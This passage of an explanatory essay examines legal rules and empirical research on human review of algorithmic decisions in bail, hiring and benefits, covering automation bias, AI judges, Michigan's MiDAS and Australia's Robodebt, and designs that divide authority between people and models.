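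High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include hiring, dismissal and some decisions by police and courts. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act.

| Rule | Human involvement it looks for | Consequence if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Enough that the decision is not "based solely" on automation | Prohibition, with exceptions for contracts, law and consent |
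| UK act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement in the decision | Usually lawful, with notice and a right to contest |
| California privacy regulations | A person who understands, analyzes and can change the result | Lawful, with a risk assessment, notice, and an opt-out or appeal in some cases |
| AI Act Article 14 | A system that people can understand, override and stop | Breach of the developer's legal duties, from December 2027 |

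None of these rules requires an organization to show that its reviewers catch mistakes. A reviewer may understand a score, consider the file and have full authority, yet still miss nearly every error. The Article 14 requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias comes closest, but people who know about a bias can still have it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasize that officials may disagree with an algorithm, and some require meaningful human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can recognize when an algorithm is wrong, and that most people can't.

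Authority to change the result helps only if the reviewer uses it selectively. Suppose a tool makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A reviewer catches half of them but also overturns 5% of the 980 correct recommendations. That leaves 10 of the tool's mistakes and adds 49 new ones, for a total of 59. To break even, the reviewer could overturn no more than about 1% of the correct recommendations.

Reviewers can also trust a system too much. Fussey and Murray (2019) studied trials in which London police officers checked alerts from live facial recognition cameras. Officers dismissed 16 of the system's 42 alerts as not credible, which filtered out some errors. They stopped 22 people, of whom the system had identified 8 correctly and 14 wrongly.

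Explanations may not solve the problem. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite an experiment in which explaining an AI system's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed tools seem acceptable. In the Loomis case, the court accepted the promise of human judgment in place of evidence that COMPAS worked in Wisconsin. An agency can then blame the official for a bad decision, the official can blame the score, and the vendor can say that its tool only gave advice. Green would instead require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

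His first objection is stronger against some kinds of review than others. A reviewer who estimates risk less accurately than a tool may still notice that the record belongs to another person. Such errors may be too rare to change an average, but they are often the ones a defendant or employee most wants caught.

### Experiments on automation bias

Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict whether defendants would miss court or commit a crime before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but considerably less accurately than the algorithm alone. They were also poor at judging when the algorithm, or their own prediction, was right. The scores raised participants' risk predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

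In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 participants, the same researchers studied people's predictions separately from their decisions. Seeing a risk score improved people's predictions but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the bail task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In a task about government loans for home repairs, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid. Even a correct score can therefore distort a decision if it leads people to neglect other goals and give risk more weight than any legislature has approved.

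Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to act as recruiters and choose among equally qualified candidates of different races. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of each race at about the same rate. When the advice favored one race, participants did too, following the most biased recommendations about 90% of the time. Even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant sometimes followed it.

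The result is troubling for laws that rely on reviewers to prevent discrimination, but the study's design made it easy to defer to the recommendations. When two candidates are equally good, there seems to be no harm in choosing the recommended one. Participants also saw only a few candidates, so the bias might have been hard to spot. Recruiters might resist more if following the recommendation meant passing over a clearly better candidate. But many real shortlists contain close calls, and small preferences in those cases can add up to a large difference between groups.

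Hiding race or gender from the tool would not necessarily help. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, modeled a reviewer with mistaken beliefs about two groups. Suppose the reviewer expects group A to score 20 points higher than group B, when the true difference is 5 points. A tool that ignores group membership gives both groups the same estimate. The reviewer moves both predictions by the same amount, and the 20-point gap remains. Now suppose the tool gives a separate estimate for each group and the reviewer puts half the weight on it. In a large sample, the gap becomes

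½ × 20 + ½ × 5 = 12.5 points.

Gillis and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment in which people estimated others' math scores. Participants who saw one average for men and women combined underestimated women relative to men, although women had done better. The gap disappeared when participants saw separate averages. The researchers caution that there may be other reasons to keep traits like gender out of a tool, and discrimination law may forbid their use. But a rule that makes a model's predictions fairer can make the final decisions less fair when a biased person reviews those predictions.

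### Why do judges override while screeners defer?

Unlike the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, judges in Virginia, Utah and the mid-Atlantic city often overrode the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the court studies that judges rely on scores too much.

Workload explains part of the difference. Green said that people who review automated bans of Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A reviewer with two minutes per case would have little time to build an argument against a recommendation. Judges can face the same pressure. In Harris County, hurried hearing officers usually kept the scheduled bail amount.

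Expertise probably matters as well, because a judge with 15 years on the bench has firm opinions about which defendants are dangerous, while an online participant has little basis for disputing a score. But most judges' overrides in the mid-Atlantic study showed that confidence does not guarantee skill. Some judges may also resist software because they already rely on another source of advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which bail judges claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to follow prosecutors' recommendations almost exclusively.

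Judges must also answer for their decisions by name, sometimes to voters, while a recruiter who rejects a good applicant rarely has to explain why. In laboratory research, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But Albright's Kentucky study suggests that accountability can also encourage deference if following a recommendation protects the decision-maker from blame.

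Finally, decision-makers learn about only some of their errors. A judge may read in the newspaper about a released defendant who committed a crime, but never about a detained defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. This gives judges a reason to override lenient recommendations more readily than harsh ones. Recruiters likewise see only how the people they hired perform, so they get no warning when a tool filters out good applicants.

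The contrast also depends partly on how researchers measure influence. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The PSA had a similarly modest effect on Dane County's judges. The participants and judges all had some basis for their own opinion. The 90% figure comes from cases where the choice was close and the advice was strongly biased. These results don't show that recruiters always defer to algorithms or that judges are immune to their influence.

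### What else is the human for?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers who add a human often fail to say what the human is supposed to do. The paper takes no position on whether humans or algorithms should decide. It describes one common error, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker adds a person to the process because people can spot unusual facts that algorithms miss. But a person who watches software all day may no longer notice what they would have seen when deciding alone.

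Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for the human in the loop. The human may correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of the person affected, or accept responsibility. The human may also slow the process down, help people deal with the system, stand in for human values, or simply keep a job. Keeping people in jobs can be a deliberate goal. The Social Science Research Council reports that unions see human-in-the-loop laws as protection against job losses, and that such bills have remained a trend in 2026.

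A reviewer's roles of correcting errors and protecting dignity can conflict. To correct errors, the reviewer should spend time on doubtful cases, but to protect dignity, they should listen to everyone, including people whose cases seem clear. If an employer gives both roles to one supervisor and also expects 60 reviews a day, the supervisor probably won't manage either.

The list also supports the best reply to Green, which is that people may value review for reasons other than accuracy. Experiments on automation bias measure whether a reviewer improves accuracy. Suppose 100 dismissed workers each speak to a manager who can reverse the decision, and the manager reinstates 3 of them. The other 97 still learn the reasons, have a chance to answer them and know who made the final decision. A study that counted only correct dismissals would find a small benefit.

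Contesting a decision can also improve accuracy, because the person affected can give the reviewer new information. A reviewer who only rereads the software's data is likely to repeat its mistake. When the packer from the SB 947 example reports her faulty scanner, the reviewer has a specific claim to investigate. This kind of review depends less on a human's ability to predict better than a model. But people must know about the decision, understand it well enough to object and have the time to do so.

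Having a person to hold responsible is harder to defend as a benefit of human review when the reviewer lacks real control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that UK and EU law focuses on certain arrangements that may not achieve their purpose, and that failures often lie outside the human's control. Blaming the reviewer can then become scapegoating. If a company gives an employee 90 seconds per case and a screen that shows only the score, the employee's signature gives the worker affected by the decision someone to blame but little evidence of who caused the mistake. The managers who set the pace and chose the screen should bear at least part of the responsibility.

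The reply to Green therefore supports review by someone who listens, gives reasons and can reverse the result, but not a silent check before the decision takes effect. Yet under Article 22 and California's regulations, an adequate check beforehand can remove a person's right to contest the decision afterward. A packer mistakenly dismissed by software who can speak to a competent reviewer the next day may be better off than one whose supervisor approved the same mistake.

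## Why not let the model decide alone?

Some human reviewers approve nearly everything, and others overturn good recommendations. A court or employer that can't fix either problem could drop the reviewer and let the model decide. Kentucky did this for some people charged with minor offenses, but its program could only release them. Letting a model also jail people, fire them or stop their benefits would need a stronger justification.

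### The case for replacement

A fixed scoring model gives the same answer for identical files, regardless of the time or who is on duty. It takes seconds, which matters to someone who would otherwise spend the night in jail waiting for a judge. Letting the model decide alone also eliminates overrides, which made results worse for 90% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study.

Software is also easier to test than a judge. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) suggests giving an AI judge the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or sex. A human judge would recognize the case the second time, but the program's operators can erase its record of the first. If the results differ without a persuasive explanation, the operators can adjust the program and test it again.

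Volokh would evaluate a program by its results and ignore how it reaches them. He names his test after John Henry, the railroad worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average professionals perform the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing who did it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average professional. When the job is judging, the panel would read written opinions and decide which are persuasive. To test fact-finding, the organizers would use cases in which they already know who is lying.

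A program that kept passing its tests could move from drafting opinions to deciding cases, much as a law firm stops checking every brief once it makes an associate a partner. Volokh would try AI judges first in arbitration, where the parties can agree to them. He thinks most American courts would need a constitutional amendment before using them.

A court would learn little about rare mistakes from ten test cases. If a program makes a disastrous error once in 1,000 cases, a ten-case test has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. A human judge may make such errors just as often, but only in one courtroom, while a statewide program would repeat the same mistake in every county.

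Existing law may leave government agencies more room to automate than it leaves courts. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) concludes that agencies could use machine learning within the main doctrines of American administrative law, including due process, equal protection, the duty to give reasons, and limits on delegating government power. In a summary of the article, Coglianese and Lehr claim that machine learning can improve accuracy and efficiency and reduce human bias, but they want officials to keep ways of engaging empathically with the public.

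Coglianese (2021) argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that algorithms, because of their mathematical properties, might carry out the wishes of democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do. For example, if a legislature sets a threshold of 25%, a model applies it in every county.

These arguments compare the model with the people who do the job now. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, tell agencies to ask whether a tool is likely to outperform the status quo. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that human failings do not by themselves justify using machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. That objection is stronger where officials actually weigh such considerations, which a Harris County hearing officer who spent a minute on each arrestee had little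 time to do.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) doubts that such a right has a sound basis. He considers decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, that officials make in large numbers and with enough past data to support predictions. This excludes many civil and criminal trials. Because people design every automated system, he takes the right to mean human judgment after the software has classified someone.

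If machines make fewer mistakes than people, accuracy is a weak argument for a right to a human decision. A person's interest in taking part is a more promising argument, but American courts let defendants speak through a lawyer. Huq infers that the law protects the choice of a representative more than personal participation. A model's decisions also have reasons behind them, which designers build in when they choose its goal and data. Those reasons may be harder to change after the fact than a judge's explanation.

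Huq also argues that automation makes government power easier to use, so requiring human involvement can limit that use, which might be desirable for lethal drones. In most areas, he expects regular audits to work better than a right that individuals must enforce separately. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the underlying idea as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

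A well-calibrated system can still fail individuals. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one caught the error until one conscientious person looked into the result. Errors like this can be too rare to affect a system's calibration.

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, in addition to regulation of whole systems. Such a right would have suited Taylor's problem better than Huq's would. It would also let an agency automate the many cases that nobody disputes.

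### Limits that better models may remove

A model given only nine facts about a defendant cannot account for a relative who will drive the defendant to court. Huq replies that information need not be divided this way. A machine can receive evidence about the individual, and a human may rely on generalizations. A language model could read the police affidavit and a letter from the defendant's lawyer, or ask the defendant questions.

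Giving the model more information also gives defendants more ways to mislead it. Once they learn that having a helpful relative lowers their score, some will invent one. The PSA largely avoids this problem because it uses court records that defendants can't alter. A model that accepts defendants' statements would need a way to check them, such as having a clerk phone the relative.

Unforeseen cases are a second limit. If an employer uses conventional software to dismiss anyone who misses three shifts without notice, it will also dismiss a worker who had to flee a wildfire. A language model might recognize that nobody wrote the rule with wildfires in mind, so this limit depends partly on how well such models interpret rules.

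In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) summarize an experiment in which they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that an earlier study had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the appeal varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Telling GPT-4o to act more like a human judge did not change its behavior.

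In a second experiment, reported in 2026, the same researchers gave GPT-5 (August 2025) a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident. In another study, 61 federal judges had already decided the same dispute. GPT-5 always reached the result that the researchers considered legally correct, while the judges reached it about half the time.

These results favor the models if the law makes sympathy irrelevant, as it generally does in a dispute over which state's law applies. They are weaker evidence about unforeseen cases, because following a precedent is easier than knowing when it should not apply. The models also received tidy files with settled facts. Results vary by task and model, as Llama 3's harsh bail decisions in the Dane County study showed.

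### Limits that accuracy does not remove

A model can be very accurate at one goal and still leave out part of what the law requires. A criminal sentence is supposed to punish, deter, protect the public and rehabilitate, and these aims often conflict. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, warns that a recidivism score can anchor judges to one aim, protecting the public by locking people up. He also describes critics' objection that the federal sentencing guidelines, which were mandatory until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, took away discretion judges needed. Donohue would use machine learning to show judges how their colleagues had sentenced similar people, and let the judges decide the sentence.

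The best reply is that judges' unwritten goals can be worse than an incomplete written objective. Volokh points out that some judges favor attractive people, friends or campaign donors. A legislature can at least add missing aims to a model's objective, though it would then have to decide how much added risk to accept for a given gain in rehabilitation. If legislators can't agree, the model's developers will choose that tradeoff.

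Full automation also removes data that people need to correct the model. The New York researchers could estimate judges' mistakes because lenient judges released people whom strict judges would have jailed. If one model applies the same rule to every case, researchers can't make that comparison.

A court could recover some of the missing data by releasing a few people at random. Suppose a model's decisions send 2,000 people to jail each year, and it predicts that 40% of them would miss court if released. The court releases 100 of them by lottery, and only 20 miss court. In a sample of 100, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the model has probably overstated the risk. The court could exclude anyone charged with a violent crime, but then it would learn nothing about that group. Someone also needs the authority to run the lottery and to respond to a defendant who stays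 in jail while another with the same score goes home.

Volokh would have an AI judge choose the result it can support most persuasively, even if its written opinion does not describe how it reached that result. He notes that human judges often can't say with confidence why they believed a witness. Software could do better, because we can test its explanations. If a model's stated reason for jailing a defendant is two missed court dates, a reviewer can delete them from the file and run the model again. If it still recommends jail, the missed dates did not decide the case.

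AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan to cut the time for a ruling on a disputed unemployment claim from three hours to five minutes. Software would analyze the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a decision, which a human referee would then sign or revise. Posner and Saran similarly had the language model Claude write the summary of their paper, which they lightly edited. They could check the summary against a paper they had written themselves, but a referee who relied on the software's account of the evidence would not have that advantage.

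Responsibility is harder to automate than explanation. Voters can't remove a model from office, and a court can't order it to pay damages. The officials who adopt it can take responsibility instead, but only if the law makes clear who they are and what they must answer for. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) argues that a legitimate system needs to give people both a rational basis for trust and a meaningful ability to exercise distrust. An accurate model may earn trust, but to act on distrust, people also need records, a place to complain, and an official who can order a change.

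### Should a judge be someone who could be judged?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment for reasons that would hold even if machines became more accurate. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves, an ideal they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose verdict is a form of self-rule because the jurors could later be defendants themselves. They conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

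Some human judges fall short of the ideal that people who make decisions should be subject to the same kind of decisions themselves. A wealthy judge who sets $500 bail is unlikely ever to sit in jail for lack of $500. But the judge, unlike a model, is still subject to the criminal law.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, one reason to make judges subject to their own rules is to discourage cruelty. If an AI judge has no grudges or career to protect, strict limits on its penalties and a right of appeal might serve the same purpose. This reply is weaker if the value of role-reversibility lies in the relationship between citizens rather than in its effects.

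Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. Volokh would ask a panel whether a program's decisions seem compassionate, even if the program cannot feel compassion. A program that passed this test might satisfy a defendant who mainly wants a shorter sentence, but it would not satisfy one who wants another person to understand what happened and choose to forgive.

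Simmons (2018), in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*, observes that a judge who shows mercy to one defendant is in a sense unfair to others who seemed less deserving. The judge may be responding to a relative's moving speech, or unconsciously to race or class. Restoring human judgment therefore brings back some of the inconsistency that the model was supposed to remove.

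The case for mercy is strongest at sentencing, where the court expresses blame. It has little bearing on a rule that can only release people, because any decision made under that rule is already in the person's favor.

### Would people accept it?

A procedure can be accurate and still lose public support. In experiments that Simmons describes, people who watched an algorithm make mistakes often went back to human predictions, even though they had seen the humans make larger mistakes. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective model for locating defective water pipes because of community pressure. The city found far fewer defective pipes per attempt once people chose where to look.

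Simmons surveyed about 600 people online about a bail hearing for a man accused of armed robbery. In some versions an experienced judge set bail alone, and in others the judge accepted a recommendation from a program with "a high degree of accuracy". Bail was either $4,000 or $20,000. In each of the four groups, 80% to 84% said the process had treated the defendant fairly. Of the 60 people who mentioned the program in their comments, 43 thought it made the process fairer.

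The survey cannot show that people would accept a model deciding alone, because a human judge made the final decision in every version. The respondents also had nothing at stake. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research in which people saw human judges as fairer than AI judges.

Information about accuracy may narrow that gap. Simmons reports a study by A.J. Wang of 3,369 people. They generally thought it less fair for a judge to consult an algorithm than to consult sentencing guidelines or a psychologist. When Wang told them the algorithm was more accurate, 66% preferred it. Participants still disapproved of algorithms that were only as accurate as the alternatives.

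Such preferences matter to the legal case for a right to a human decision. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have relied on moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support. If people became comfortable with automated decisions, a right to a human decision would lose some political support, though the moral claims could remain. Public comfort is also weak evidence that a system works, since people may not know how often it is wrong.

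### How Michigan automated accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide alone for almost two years. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began operating in October 2013, compared what people had reported when claiming benefits with records from their employers. If the two did not match, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If the person didn't reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud and send a bill.

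The agency demanded repayment of the benefits, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest. An alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency collected by taking part of people's wages and their tax refunds.

Some of the mismatches came from averaging. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose her job, and correctly claim benefits for the other eight weeks. Spreading her pay over the quarter gives $500 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits.

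Huq uses an example from philosophy to help explain why such an average is poor evidence of wrongdoing. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend believes it because she is looking at it. If they are wrong, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend has reason to have her eyes checked, because her belief was supposed to depend on the screen's actual color.

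The $500 average is like the owner's belief, because it would be the same whichever weeks the worker had worked. Huq argues that punishing people on such evidence will not deter them. An honest claimant would receive the same penalty as a dishonest one.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that about 93% were wrong. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings in which staff had played some part, and about 44% of those were wrong, which is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Staff may have handled cases with clearer evidence, so the difference between the two rates does not measure the benefit of human review.

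A system can have error rates like these and still be right about most people. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a check flags all of them along with 13% of the honest claimants. It will flag 12,870 innocent people, so about 93% of its flags will be wrong. An agency that uses the flags only to decide whose records to examine will waste staff time, but one that treats every flag as proof will punish thousands of innocent people.

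Claimants sued in both federal and state courts. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed a due process claim against agency officials to continue. At that stage the court had to assume the claimants' account was true, and they alleged that the agency had taken their property without adequate notice or a chance to respond. The constitutional problem was the missing procedure, so a human who made the same findings in the same way could also have violated due process.

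The state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The agency argued that the claimants had sued too late, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the date the agency took their money. In 2022 the court held that they could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. People who had lost wages and tax refunds to a quick automated process therefore waited about seven years for the state to agree to compensate them.

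Australia made a similar mistake without using machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, a program called Robodebt took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income in every two-week period. But the law based benefits on what people earned in each period, so an average could not by itself prove that they owed money. The government conceded this in a 2019 court case, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

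The software had done the division correctly, so an employee who checked only the arithmetic would have approved every debt. A more accurate calculation would not have made the debts lawful. To prevent the harm, someone with the power to stop the program had to ask whether the law allowed the agency to use an average at all.

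## How should authority be divided in practice?

Courts and employers can divide decisions between people and models in at least four ways. They can show a person the model's advice in every case, or only when the advice is likely to help. They can send some cases to a person and let the model decide the rest. Or they can let the model make only decisions that favor the person concerned, such as releasing a defendant without bail.

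| Design | What the model does | Who can decide against the person | What the institution needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on every case | Advises in all cases | A human | Whether people use the advice well |
| Selective advice | Advises in some cases | A human | When people are likely to be wrong |
| Learning to defer | Decides some cases | The model or a human | How well each decides each kind of case |
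| One-sided automation | Makes favorable decisions | A human | How risky the favored group is |

### Advice on every case

Most bail tools advise the judge in every case. Every defendant still gets a hearing, but the judges determine whether the policy behind the advice has any effect. New York City's tool recommended release without bail in 88% of cases from 2021 to 2023, at similar rates across racial groups. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025), an update from an advocacy group, reports that judges did not follow these recommendations and were not consistent across races. The 88% figure does not show whether the tool's recommendations or the judges' decisions were better.

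Constant advice can also make good judgments worse. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed an experiment in which participants estimated a defendant's risk, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 36% of predictions, the participant's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made the final prediction worse in 32% of those cases.

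### Advice only where it helps

Noti and Chen built a system that tries to avoid this problem. The participant first estimates the risk that a defendant will violate the terms of release. A second model, trained on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people, then predicts whether the algorithm's estimate will be more accurate than the participant's. If so, the participant sees the algorithm's estimate and may revise their own, and otherwise the first estimate stands.

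They tested the system on 1,096 online workers, who each made predictions about 50 defendants. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction scores 1. A prediction above 30% counts as high risk.

| When participants saw the advice | Accuracy | Harmless people rated high risk | Violators rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
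| Every time | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the system expected it to help (37% of predictions) | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when the algorithm was in fact closer | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The last row shows the most that better timing could achieve, because the researchers used the known outcomes to choose when to show the advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

Selective advice was more accurate overall than constant advice, but it missed more violators. At the observed rates, in a group of 1,000 defendants that included 300 violators, selective advice would produce about 106 fewer false alarms and 29 more missed violators. A court that considers a missed violator more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore prefer constant advice, despite its lower accuracy.

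Participants also responded more strongly to advice they saw less often. When their estimate differed from the algorithm's, they adopted its exact figure 73.5% of the time under the selective system, compared with 30.5% when advice was always shown. This helps if the advice appears at the right time, but the system chose correctly whether to show it in only 74% of predictions. A judge who sees a score only occasionally might take it as a sign that they have made a mistake.

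Another drawback of constant advice was that participants began to imitate the algorithm. Those who never saw advice predicted zero risk 10.5% of the time, and these predictions were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never predicted zero, and participants who always saw its advice almost never did either. Those who received selective advice still predicted zero 11% of the time.

Noti and Chen caution that online workers may respond differently from judges. The participants also did not attend a hearing, where they might have gained private information. In Dane County, even the best rule for choosing when to show the PSA offered only a small gain. If a court calculates a score but withholds it from the judge, the defendant should still learn that it exists, because withholding it can affect the result.

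### Learning to defer

Learning to defer goes further by letting the model decide some cases. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, also call this approach routing. A routing rule chooses r for each case to minimize the expected loss

E[(1 − r) × L(model, Y) + r × L(human, Y)].

Here Y is the outcome, L is the loss from the decision given that outcome, and E is the average over cases. The human decides when r = 1, and the model decides when r = 0. The best rule sends each case to whichever has the lower expected loss, given the facts on record.

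Suppose half of a court's cases are driving offenses and half are disputes between relatives. In driving cases, the model's expected loss is 0.10 and the judge's is 0.14. In family disputes, the model's is 0.30 and the judge's is 0.20, because the judge hears from the relatives. The average loss is 0.20 if the model decides everything, 0.17 if the judge does, and 0.15 if each handles the cases they decide better.

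The gain from combining a judge with a model comes from the differences between them. Rastogi and colleagues classify these differences, which include goals, information and past experience. They criticize experiments that test untrained people on expert tasks, or that give people no information the model lacks, because there is little reason to expect the combination to help under those conditions. The same criticism applies to using studies of online workers to draw conclusions about judges.

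A court also has trouble estimating L(human, Y) because selective labels hide many of the judge's mistakes. The judge's performance may change once the easy cases are gone.

Minimizing loss can conflict with the right to a hearing. A designer might try to protect that right by adding a penalty whenever the model decides against someone entitled to be heard. Suppose the penalty is 0.15, and for some type of case the model's expected loss is 0.10 and the judge's is 0.30. The model's total is 0.25, still below the judge's 0.30, so the defendant loses the hearing because judges handle such cases badly. Raising the penalty to 0.25 would protect this defendant, but not one in a case where the judge's expected loss exceeds the model's by more than 0.25.

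The right to a hearing must therefore be a constraint. The court sets r = 1 for everyone who has the right and has not waived it, then minimizes loss over the remaining cases. The model may still advise the judge, but the hearing must meet the law's standard for human involvement.

Courts applying the Mathews test weigh the burden of procedure to decide which kinds of decisions require a hearing. Once a court has decided that a kind of decision requires one, an official cannot cancel one defendant's hearing because it seems unlikely to change the result. A person whose file looks bad may need the hearing most, to explain what the file leaves out.

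### Automating only favorable decisions

Kentucky's automatic release program avoids this conflict because it can release people but not detain them. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes the program as still in operation, under the name Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol. If a defendant doesn't qualify, staff must call a judge within 24 hours of booking and provide the police citation, criminal history, risk scores and a recommendation.

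The list of eligible charges, which people wrote, excludes more cases than the model's risk score does. Albright found that only 34% of cases involved eligible charges, while 75% had a low enough risk score. The arrest also had to be an ordinary one, which excluded people arrested on a warrant for missing court.

Albright estimated the program's effects by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants in the same counties before and after it began. The method assumes that outcomes for the two groups would have changed in parallel without the program.

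| Eligible defendants | Before the program | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Released within one day | 76.6% | +13.7 points |
| Average time in jail | 48.9 hours | −42% |
| Missed a court date | 10.7% | +3.3 points |
| New arrest before the case ended | 8.4% | +0.7 points |

The change in new arrests was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.7. For each additional missed court date, defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail. A county that considers 26 days in jail worse than one missed court date would favor the program on that comparison.

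The program lost some useful human judgment. Albright estimates that the additional people it released without bail conditions were about twice as likely to miss court as the people judges were already releasing that way. Still, only about 6.5% of the additional group missed court because they had no bail conditions.

Bypassing the judge also saved time. Some defendants would otherwise have received unsecured bail, which they pay only if they break the terms of release. About 12% of them got out within a day only because of the program, with no significant increase in misconduct.

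One-sided automation can also give other defendants longer hearings. Suppose a court has 1,000 cases and 3 minutes for each. If a rule releases 600 people without a hearing, the other 400 can have 7.5 minutes each. At Kentucky's eligibility rate of 21%, the remaining 790 would get only 3.8 minutes each. The benefit disappears if the county responds by cutting judges' hours. Longer hearings may not improve decisions, though they give defendants more chance to correct the record. In Kentucky, the bail amounts that judges set for ineligible defendants did not change, so judges did not become harsher to compensate for the automatic releases.

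The releases carry a risk to public safety. If Albright's estimates held for the 600 people in the example, about 20 more would miss court and about 4 more would be arrested again, though the change in arrests could plausibly range from 2 fewer to 10 more. But a rule that releases 60% of defendants would have to release riskier people than Kentucky's did, so the numbers could be higher.

Errors in individual cases are another risk. A clerk might overlook a conviction under a different name, or the file might omit a threat the defendant made to a neighbor. Without a hearing, nobody may notice the error before the release. A court could let police or prosecutors hold a case for a judge if they state specific facts, with a short deadline so that holds do not become routine. It could also check a random sample of releases for errors in the record.

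An institution can narrow an automatic rule if the risks prove too high. In *Update From Chief Justice Minton 8-11-21*, Minton (2021) announced that defendants at high risk of missing court no longer qualified for automatic release under Kentucky's emergency release schedule. Judges again decided whether to release them.

An employer could use the same approach for discipline. If the equipment log shows that a scanner failed, software could cancel the worker's warning automatically, while a manager would have to decide on any dismissal. Hiring is harder to automate in this way because places are limited, so advancing one applicant automatically may leave no interview for another.

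### Designing recommendations for the people who read them

When a human makes the final decision, the most accurate recommendation is not always the most useful one. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes how McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) classify decisions by whether people comply with a recommendation and use those classes to design better recommendations.

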